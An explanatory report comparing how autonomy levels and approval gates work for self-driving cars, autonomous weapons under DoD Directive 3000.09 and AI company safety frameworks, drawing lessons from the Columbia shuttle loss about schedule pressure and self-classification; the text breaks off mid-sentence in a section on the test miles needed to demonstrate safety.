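# Staged autonomy levels and capability gates: do they hold in practice?

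## What autonomy ladders and gates are, and what it means for a gate to hold

An autonomy ladder is an ordered set of levels that describes how much a system does without a person. The most familiar is the scale for cars from the standards body SAE International. The US Department of Defense categorizes weapons by what the human operator does, and AI companies use a related scale to rank their models by how dangerous the models' abilities are. A gate is a rule, added to such a scale, that bars a system from moving to the next level or being released until its developer has met a stated condition.

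The condition for passing a gate might be a safety record, a review by senior officials, or a set of protections against misuse. Meeting it takes time and money, and the people who want the system released usually have a date in mind. So a gate can be written down and still not hold when that date arrives.

### From a ladder to a gate

The earliest well-known ladder comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. It set out ten levels for dividing a task between operator and computer. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter a popular idea that a system was either automated or not, according to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*.

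In the wording that most later papers use, the person at level 1 makes every decision without help. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. For example, an underwater arm unscrewing a nut would wait for the operator's approval at level 5, but at level 7 it would remove the nut and then tell the operator.

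The ten levels don't specify whether an arm at level 5 should move to level 7, or what anyone would have to show first. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replied in his book that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper".

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) came closer to guidance. It split a system's work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and gave each its own scale from manual to automatic. A drone that gathers and analyses sensor data by itself but leaves the choice of target to a person would score high on two functions and low on a third. A single overall score would hide this difference, so if a gate refers to one, someone still has to choose which function counts. The paper also gave designers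 sensible but non-binding criteria for choosing a level: chiefly how well people perform alongside the automation, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

Later scales are similar. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) deals with machines that share control with people. It cites SAE's six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and defines each level in its own framework as a set of actions open to the automation. Designers can use these definitions to compare variants, but they don't establish whether any variant is fit for the road.

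A ladder implies that higher levels are better. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" for this reason. On a single scale, more automation has to mean less human control, and full automation looks like the goal. He would put automation and human control on separate axes and aim for high levels of both. People who write gates tend to adopt the same single scale, so their rules cover when a system moves up but not whether it should.

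A promotion is a decision to let a system operate at a higher level of autonomy or with less supervision. A complete gate for promotions has eight parts:

- The level is the rung or category to which the rule applies.
- The trigger is the event that brings the rule into force, such as a permit application or a test score above a set line.
- The evidence is whatever the developer has to produce, for instance miles driven or test results.
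- The decision-maker is the person or body that judges the evidence and answers yes or no.
- The required safeguards are the protective measures that have to be working before the system operates at that level.
- A waiver is a formal decision to skip a required review or condition.
- Revision is the procedure for changing the rule itself.
- Demotion is a decision to move a system back to a lower level or withdraw its permission.

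People can still do things that a policy's text leaves out. For example, if a policy has no waiver clause, managers can skip a condition anyway, but they leave no record of who decided.

### The two directions in which gates run

Cars and weapons are allowed more autonomy when there is evidence that they are safe. Where the law requires a permit, a company must keep the safety driver until it persuades a regulator that the car can drive without one. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons takes a similar approach. It did not ban them but required what the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called "a much more rigorous review and approval process", as quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016).

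Gates for AI models work in the opposite direction, because the tests look for dangerous abilities and finding them leads to restrictions. A company's safety framework, its published policy on such abilities, names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A threshold might be, for instance, a certain level of ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

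The difference matters most when evidence is thin. A carmaker that cannot show its system is safe must keep a human driver in the car. But an AI company whose tests fail to show that a model is dangerous may release it with lighter safeguards, even though the model hasn't been shown to be safe. A framework can prevent this by requiring the company to show through tests that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which is much harder than looking for the ability and not finding it.

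Direction also affects which level a developer wants to claim. A driverless-car company benefits from claiming a high level because it sells cars that need no driver. Under its own safety framework, an AI company benefits from a finding that its model is below the threshold, even while its marketing emphasizes the model's capabilities. But incentives can vary within an industry. Where permits are required at or above a certain level of automation, a carmaker can avoid the requirement by calling its system driver assistance. In each case, the label that suits the developer is a poor guide to the actual level, so someone else has to check it.

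### Five tests for whether a gate held

A gate held if all of these are true:

1. The organisation set the condition in advance.
2. The evidence came before the decision.
3. The decision waited for the evidence, or the decision-maker could have refused.
4. Nobody loosened the condition shortly before it would have applied.
5. Someone without a stake in the schedule could say no.

A gate can hold even if the launch goes ahead on schedule, provided the developer met the condition in time and the gate could really have stopped the launch. A developer can also revise a threshold without backing away from its commitment, since a threshold written before the systems existed may well need correcting. Suspicion is reasonable when the revision loosens the rule just before it would have constrained the developer and rests on no new evidence about the danger.

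Whether a system later causes harm is not a test of whether its gate held, because a system that skipped its gate may do no harm for years, and one that passed honestly may still crash.

The space shuttle is a useful test case from outside all three fields because investigators saw NASA's internal paperwork. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (August 2003) traces how NASA came to launch Columbia that January despite knowing that insulating foam kept breaking off the external fuel tank. During that launch, a piece of foam struck the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

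NASA's gate for such problems was the "In-Flight Anomaly" classification. A specific part of the agency had to resolve any event in this class before the next launch, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Until 2002, NASA had classified every foam loss it noticed from the left bipod ramp, a part of the tank, this way. In October 2002, a chunk of about 240 cubic inches came off that ramp during a launch of Atlantis and hit the ring that attaches a booster to the tank. The agency's photo analysts recommended the usual classification, but the managers on the programme's control board declined and gave the tank engineers an "action" to find the cause.

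Managers classified the event as an "action," which did not hold up a launch. The control board wanted the engineers' answer by December 5, though it planned the next launch for November 10, and the due date later slipped past Columbia's planned return as well. NASA flew two missions without the answer. The gate's condition had been set in advance and was strict, with the burden on whoever wanted to fly, but it did not apply to this event because of the label managers chose.

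NASA still held a readiness review, on October 31. The tank project's manager presented a case for flying that wrongly described the ramp's design as unchanged. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of no repeat at 99 percent, although nobody had fixed anything. The investigators put the rate of such losses at about one mission in ten. Those present debated the case and changed the foam's label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". NASA then signed the certificate for flight.

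The Columbia investigators quote Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger, who had described this sort of loosening. When engineering cannot keep up with the launch schedule, he wrote, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time". He thought this happened subtly, often with arguments that looked logical. Each flight that returned became a reason to approve the next one, even though the damage to the shuttle was a warning.

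The shuttle programme had safety staff who were supposed to be able to say no, but it controlled their resources. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that he had to assess his own activities independently. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by the journalist Graham Warwick. The board recommended a separate engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only that authority would grant waivers from technical standards, and it would also decide what counts as an anomaly, the decision that had let the foam problem pass.

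Some evidence suggests that independence of this kind works. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, programme managers cannot change a requirement without approval from the organisation that owns it. The Air Force has an outside body, the Aerospace Corporation, verify that its rockets are ready for launch. The board's report gives a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these rockets, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, and the board credits the outside checks with much of the difference. The comparison is loose, since the two groups presumably also differed in rockets and budgets.

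### Signs that a schedule or a rival drove the decision

Failing one of the tests shows that a gate did not hold. Blaming a schedule or a competitor requires further evidence, because people also misjudge risks when they have no deadline. The useful kinds of evidence are written deadlines, internal statements, and timing.

The shuttle investigators had all of these. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, which meant ten flights in under 16 months. More than half the slides in the monthly briefings to NASA's Administrator typically covered the remaining margin before that date, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. A December 2002 chart on how the shuttle programme was protecting the date lists "Reduced Structural Inspection Requirements". Several senior managers told the investigators that there was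 no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the documents supported the workforce. Documents written before a decision are better evidence than denials or complaints made afterwards. Even so, the investigators wrote only that the schedule "appears" to have influenced the choice not to class the October foam loss as an anomaly.

Timing is weaker evidence of whether a gate held, because people finish work near deadlines. NASA's integration office closed a foam anomaly from 1992 two days before the next flight, but the rule made that flight the deadline, so the timing is little evidence of haste.

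Drug regulation better illustrates what timing can show, because there are enough decisions to count. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the US Food and Drug Administration approves a disproportionate number of drugs just before its official deadlines, and that these drugs later have more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, whatever the deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly answer this objection by looking at dates with no legal force. Approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before national holidays, and those drugs also have more adverse effects, including deaths. There is no obvious reason why riskier drugs would be ready for approval just before a holiday. Cohen, Gurun and Li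 attribute the pattern to regulators trying to finish pending work before these dates and reviewing it less carefully.

These patterns emerge across many approvals, though, and can't prove that any single approval was improper. An AI company makes a handful of major releases a year and a weapons programme may face one big review in a decade, so in these fields investigators can use timing mostly to decide where to look for documents. Showing that competition influenced an approval takes the same kinds of evidence. A memo that cites a rival's launch as the reason to skip a test is strong evidence. A release date that moves forward a week after a competitor's announcement is suggestive, and the mere existence of a competitor proves very little, since nearly every developer has one.

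### Why the record is skewed

Most of what outsiders know about gates comes from the ones that failed. After a crash, investigators can demand documents. But when a manager quietly delays a launch by three weeks to finish a test, the only trace may be the later launch date. One member of the Columbia board made a similar point in remarks that SpaceRef published, saying that the nature of such investigations causes the good work "to get lost".

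The foam data show how far this can distort a count. Five of the seven known losses from the bipod ramp happened on Columbia's flights, which the investigators attributed to better camera coverage rather than a fault in the vehicle. Columbia had carried equipment to photograph the tank from early on, and usable pictures of the ramp existed for 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of 30 for the shuttle Discovery. Two of the seven losses were found only after the accident, when the board made NASA review its old images.

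The known cases from driverless cars, weapons and AI models are not a representative sample, so they cannot show what percentage of gates hold. Companies that have to report crashes, or choose to publish test results, give critics more to find than companies that disclose nothing, and military reviews are often secret. Apparent successes can be over-reported too. A company that delays a product on safety grounds has good reason to announce it, and may have had other reasons for the delay, so a gate that appears to have held needs as much checking as one that failed.

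## How levels are defined and who assigns them

A gate applies to a system only after someone has decided the system's level. That decision alone can determine the outcome, as it did with the shuttle's foam. Cars, weapons and AI models each have their own scheme for assigning levels.

### Cars: six levels based on the maker's intent

The scheme for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE first issued it in 2014 and now publishes it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The April 2021 revision clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). That revision was still the current edition in early 2026.

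The levels depend on who drives and who responds when something goes wrong. J3016 calls driving the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system can handle. A person performing the fallback can resume driving or stop the car, but a system has to bring the car to a stable stop by itself, for instance by parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

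A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it to handle, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The domain might be traffic jams on motorways for one system and the centre of a single city for another.

With these terms, the six levels are:

- **Level 0, no driving automation.** The driver does everything. A car with automatic emergency braking is still at Level 0, because the brakes intervene for a moment and the system never takes over part of the driving for any length of time.
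- **Level 1, driver assistance.** The system either steers or controls speed, but not both at once. Toyota's Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is an example when it works alone.
- **Level 2, partial automation.** The system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, but they must keep watching, so it stays at Level 2.
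- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The system does all the driving within its domain. The person can stop supervising but has to take over on request. Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 for slow motorway traffic.
- **Level 4, high automation.** The system also performs the fallback, so nobody has to be ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers this way within limited service areas.
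- **Level 5, full automation.** The system can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could. No carmaker sells one.

The line between Levels 3 and 4 matters most to the person in the driver's seat, who can sleep at Level 4 but not at Level 3. A Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it signals for help, and its user must also notice obvious faults such as a broken suspension part. Some Level 3 systems can pull over on their own when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 unless they can reach a safe stop whenever needed.

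A level applies to a feature, not to a whole car. The same car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 automated parking, and its level at any moment depends on which feature the driver has switched on.

The manufacturer assigns the level. J3016 includes a flow chart of questions for doing so, with a note that the information needed to answer them "cannot be empirically derived", because someone watching a car steer itself down a motorway would see the same thing at Levels 2, 3 and 4. The levels differ in whom the manufacturer expects to handle a problem, which depends on the design and the instructions to the user. For the same reason, a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is neglecting the job of driving, and the system's level does not change.

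So a level does not indicate how well a system drives. Neither a poor crash record at Level 4 nor very good performance at Level 2 changes a system's level. J3016 is voluntary and expressly imposes no requirements on the systems it describes.

J3016 also doesn't require developers to go through the levels in order. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 vehicles for decades, and they were running long before anyone sold a Level 3 car. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, tested a highway system that depended on the driver, but dropped it after the employees testing it stopped paying attention. The project then went directly to developing cars that need no driver.

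A level number alone omits the conditions a system can handle. The airport shuttle is Level 4, and so is a robotaxi that has to cope with cyclists and roadworks. SAE's committee acknowledged that a system's role is independent of the conditions in which it performs that role, and that the standard combines the two into one scale "for simplicity". An accurate description at Levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the domain, but advertisements and news reports usually give only the level.

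### The case against the SAE levels

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, has long criticised the use of the levels outside engineering. He objects, for example, that a company road-testing a car that will eventually drive itself can put an employee behind the wheel and call the car Level 2 because a person is supervising. If the local rules on testing begin at Level 3, the company avoids them. Koopman would replace the numbers with a few modes named for what the person has to do, with a separate one for test vehicles.

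Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, made a similar proposal in 2023 to describe systems by whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Drivers can understand this without learning what a fallback is. It also separates Super Cruise from systems that need hands on the wheel, whereas J3016 puts both in the same level.

Other critics object to Level 3 itself because they doubt that someone who has been reading or watching a film can understand a traffic situation and act on it within several seconds. J3016 requires the system to issue a takeover request early enough for an appropriate response, but it sets no minimum time beyond those few seconds.

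The standard's defenders can answer much of this from its text. SAE's committee wrote J3016 to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", so criticizing it for not ensuring safety faults it for something it wasn't meant to do. They can also reply to Koopman that a test driver doesn't change the level, because the level depends on the design. A system designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 while an employee supervises it, and a company that calls it Level 2 is misusing the standard.

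It is reasonable to classify a system by what its manufacturer intends, but only the manufacturer knows that intent. It can say that its product is only driver assistance for now and that it hopes to offer more later, and no test can prove otherwise. The best-known dispute of this kind is over Tesla's Level 2 label for its Full Self-Driving software. The levels also do more than define terms, because SAE lists "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among their purposes. If a legislature requires permits from Level 3 up, the manufacturer's description of its own intentions helps decide whether the rule applies.

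### Weapons: categories based on who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than by how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile guides itself to the target. Such a weapon may perform other tasks by itself, such as tracking and ranking possible targets and timing the shot, provided the operator still chooses the target. People often call this "human in the loop".

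An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself after someone activates it. A clear example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area for up to nine hours, listens for signals that match a stored library of enemy radars, and dives into the source. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Harpy's manufacturer openly calls it autonomous. The drone is decades old, which shows that a weapon can meet the definition without modern AI.

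Operator-supervised autonomous weapons choose their own targets, but an operator can step in and stop them ("human on the loop"). The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, works this way in its automatic mode. According to Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a person normally controls the gun directly and switches on the automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person could track. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition.

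The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons seem to overlap, because the first depends on ability and the second on intention. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. A weapon that can act alone, but whose owners intend to keep a person in charge, seems to fit both.

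The Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril, is one such weapon. Anduril markets it as having an operator "on the loop", according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each strike, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use. Its category therefore depends partly on operating procedure, which is easier to change than the drone's hardware.

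Even an ordinary missile's category depends on how people use it. The directive counts "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous if the operators' tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. The same missile would be harder to classify if it were fired towards an area full of other vehicles.

Operators may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to engage its members. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. Just Security describes a case the definition does not settle, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether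 they are still attacking the group the commander selected or choosing targets themselves.

The categories also leave out software that is not part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the decision to strike is moving into programs that combine sensor data, pick targets and assign drones to them. People still tend to apply the definition to the drone or missile, so a program could make the decision the directive was written to govern while each drone it commands counts as semi-autonomous. CSIS would extend the definition to any such software. This seems to fit the directive's purpose, but unless the extension were carefully limited, it would bring many ordinary planning tools under weapons rules.

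### Why there is no "human in the loop" rule

Every weapon in these categories must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, although many people, including senior officers, believe it does. CSIS quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy required a person "within the decision cycle", and a four-star general who described the same limit on lethal force against people. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

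Horowitz writes that his office left the phrase out on purpose. The phrase suggests continuous supervision of each weapon, which even many existing guided missiles don't have after launch. People can exercise judgment before a weapon fires. With the Phalanx, a commander authorises its use to protect the ship and an operator decides when to switch it to automatic mode, although nobody approves each burst of fire.

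The directive adds conditions that help make this earlier judgment effective. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Operators must be trained in what the system can and can't do, and its controls must make clear which actions are theirs.

The meaning of "appropriate" remains open. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon. Flexibility is useful because a rule strict enough for an autonomous tank in a city could stop a ship from defending itself against a dozen missiles. But it also leaves reviewers with no fixed threshold for refusing a weapon, and two reviewers acting in good faith could reach opposite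 conclusions about the same one.

Horowitz complains that the widespread misreading makes officers avoid projects the policy allows. People who want a limit on autonomous weapons can't rely on the misreading either, because it stops restraining anyone who reads the directive.

The text may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public.

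### Who decides a weapon's category

A weapon's category determines whether it needs senior review, the extra approval by top Pentagon officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some autonomous ones, including supervised systems like the Phalanx that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review.

The directive makes the military service or agency developing a weapon responsible for submitting it for senior review if it requires one. If the weapon is exempt, Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to require a record of the exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. A working group with members from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service or agency asks.

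A military service classifies its weapon by how it intends to use it, much as a carmaker using J3016 classifies a system by how it intends the driver to behave. The service's classification has an immediate effect under the Pentagon's own rules, but the carmaker's has one only where a law refers to the levels.

### AI models: thresholds based on dangerous abilities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic loosely modelled the framework's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. An ASL is a set of safeguards, but the first version also used ASL numbers to label the models that needed those safeguards.

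ASL-1 was for models that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model at this level might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but the instructions would be too unreliable to be useful or would contain nothing a search engine couldn't find. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2.

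A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic would then need much stronger security against theft of the model, and it promised not to deploy the model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before training ASL-3 models.

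OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, with four risk levels from Low to Critical. The April 2025 version kept two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical could create new routes to such harm. The framework requires safeguards before release for models at either threshold, and also during development for those at Critical.

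In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (ones with decent defences), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, when equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

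Both Critical conditions describe a model acting by itself, so they partly measure autonomy, but they don't depend on whether OpenAI would allow the model to work without supervision. A model could be Critical even if employees approved every command it ran, just as an Altius drone could fly a mission alone while its operator approves each strike.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The cybersecurity thresholds included the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security and the ability to help an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure.

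DeepMind's cyber threshold for automation is lower than OpenAI's High threshold, at least on paper, because it concerns attacks on organisations with limited security, which are easier to attack than the reasonably hardened ones in OpenAI's definition. The same model could therefore cross DeepMind's threshold without crossing OpenAI's. The consequences of reaching a threshold also differed. DeepMind's first framework set out graded protections against theft and misuse but did not fix in advance exactly which would apply. Instead, it called for a response plan when a model neared a threshold.

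The approach spread at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

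That last promise is strict, but the commitments were voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government "as appropriate". A company could therefore comply fully while setting a threshold so high that its models would not reach it for years.

### The three schemes compared

| | SAE J3016 | Directive 3000.09 | AI company frameworks |
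|---|---|---|---|
| **What the levels measure** | How the person and the system divide the driving and the fallback | Whether an operator or the weapon selects the target | How much a model could contribute to severe harm |
| **Who assigns them** | The manufacturer | The service or agency developing the weapon, with advice if it asks | The company that built the model |
| **Evidence needed** | The maker's design intent, which no test can establish | A record of the intended use | Tests of the model's abilities, which the company usually selects and interprets |
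| **What follows from the level** | Nothing under the standard itself, though laws may attach permits or duties | Senior review before formal development and before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt | Stronger safeguards before release and sometimes during development |

AI thresholds have an advantage over the other schemes because they depend on what a model can do, whatever its maker intends. An outsider with enough access could in principle find that the company had misclassified its model, but couldn't check a carmaker's intentions in the same way. In practice, though, the AI definitions contain words like "substantially" and "reasonably hardened", and a company employee usually decides which test score satisfies them.

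### Self-classification

In all three schemes, the organization that wants the system also classifies it. There are sensible reasons for this self-classification. The carmaker knows what it built its system to do, the military service knows how it plans to use the weapon, and the AI company has the model months before anyone else. An outside classifier would need much of the same information and would probably have to get it from these organizations.

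Self-classification can weaken a gate even when no one lies or breaks a rule. The definitions allow more than one honest answer, and the people choosing know which answer brings extra work. An engineer who thinks a drone is probably semi-autonomous has little reason to ask the working group for a second opinion.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice this than an openly waived rule. US law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives a requirement under the directive, and to report each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A weapon that its service has classed as semi-autonomous would presumably appear in neither the notices nor the reports. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's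 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have little public information to check the labels against.

Cars are easier to check than AI models because anyone can watch them on the road and compare their behavior with the maker's claims. AI companies publish test results for many of their models, but outsiders often can't repeat the tests.

A classification can also go out of date. If a unit using a drone like the Altius stopped requiring an operator to approve each strike, the drone would become an autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without new approval, but the commanders themselves are responsible for enforcing this rule.

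## Driverless-car permits and the miles needed to show safety

In the United States, permission for a car to drive itself comes from the states, not from its SAE level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety agency, does not license driverless cars before companies use them and mostly acts on defects afterwards. California requires companies to earn a series of permits, while Texas required none until 2026.

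### California's permits, stage by stage

California has licensed tests with a person behind the wheel since September 2014. In April 2018 it added permits for testing without a driver and for opening a service to the public, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules on April 28, 2026, which it summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company with ordinary-sized cars now goes through three stages:

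1. **Testing with a driver.** A test driver sits behind the wheel, monitors the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately.
2. **Driverless testing.** The company can apply after 50,000 miles of testing with a driver. It also has to describe its safety case, a formal argument that the system is safe enough.
3. **Deployment.** After another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, the company can apply to offer the cars to the public.

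Vehicles over 10,000 pounds need 500,000 miles at each stage. Members of the public may ride along during testing, but the company can't charge them.

Companies have to show that their cars are safe mainly through a safety case, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The company has to explain where the car will drive, how remote staff assist it, and how the company tests the software and investigates incidents. The definition doesn't specify an unreasonable crash rate, so DMV staff have to judge whether the risk is unreasonable.

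California's DMV works from a description of a company's safety evidence because the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department can hire outside experts and demand more information about particular incidents. But after companies complained about the burden, it dropped a proposal to make them file an updated safety case within 10 business days of any material change.

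The DMV also dropped its best-known statistic, the count of "disengagements", or times when a system stopped driving or a test driver took over. Companies had opposed expanding these reports, with some justification. The count included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a company with cautious test drivers looked worse than one with bolder drivers. Companies now report only failures that keep the system from driving reliably.

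California relies less than SAE does on what the manufacturer says when classifying a car. A car with a Level 3 or higher system counts as an autonomous test vehicle even while someone supervises it, which should prevent the relabelling that Koopman complained about. The DMV may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage to decide whether a car has such a system.

A permit covers only the operation the company described. Inside Global Tech, a blog from the law firm Covington, lists seven kinds of change that need new approval, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. A company that wants to test driverless cars in new conditions must first drive in those conditions with a safety driver. The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather without suspending it. Regulators may be more willing to demote a company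 when the penalty is smaller than a shutdown.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Its pilot permits let companies carry passengers for free, and its deployment permits let them charge fares. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit and must give the commission a passenger safety plan. The DMV's new rules left these requirements unchanged, according to Covington (2026).

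The commission's mileage data made an early outside comparison possible. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers over about one million driverless miles. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, crashed much more often than those drivers over about 750,000 miles. Both companies had obtained California's driverless permits, which suggests that the reviewers could not tell a good system from a poor one in advance. (The DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023.)

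### Texas asks for much less

A 2017 Texas law let companies run driverless cars without a state permit. Under a 2025 law, every company operating such cars commercially has needed an authorisation since May 28, 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

To get authorization in Texas, a company has to affirm that its cars obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law and can stop safely if the system fails. The cars also need registration and insurance. The requirements listed in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* do not include test mileage. The authorization requirement took effect after Waymo had already begun serving Dallas, Houston, Austin and San Antonio.

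Texas relies more on oversight after cars are on the road. Its Department of Motor Vehicles opened a public complaint process in June 2026 (Texas DMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). But the department is unlikely to act unless a car's behaviour could cause serious injury or death, according to The Dallas Express. That threshold would probably exclude many of the complaints from Austin about stalled cars.

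### How many miles would prove a car is safe?

Neither state requires a statistical demonstration of safety, and the arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95 percent confident that a car's true rate is below *r*, its fleet has to drive so far without a fatal crash that a car with rate *r* would manage it only 5 percent of the time:

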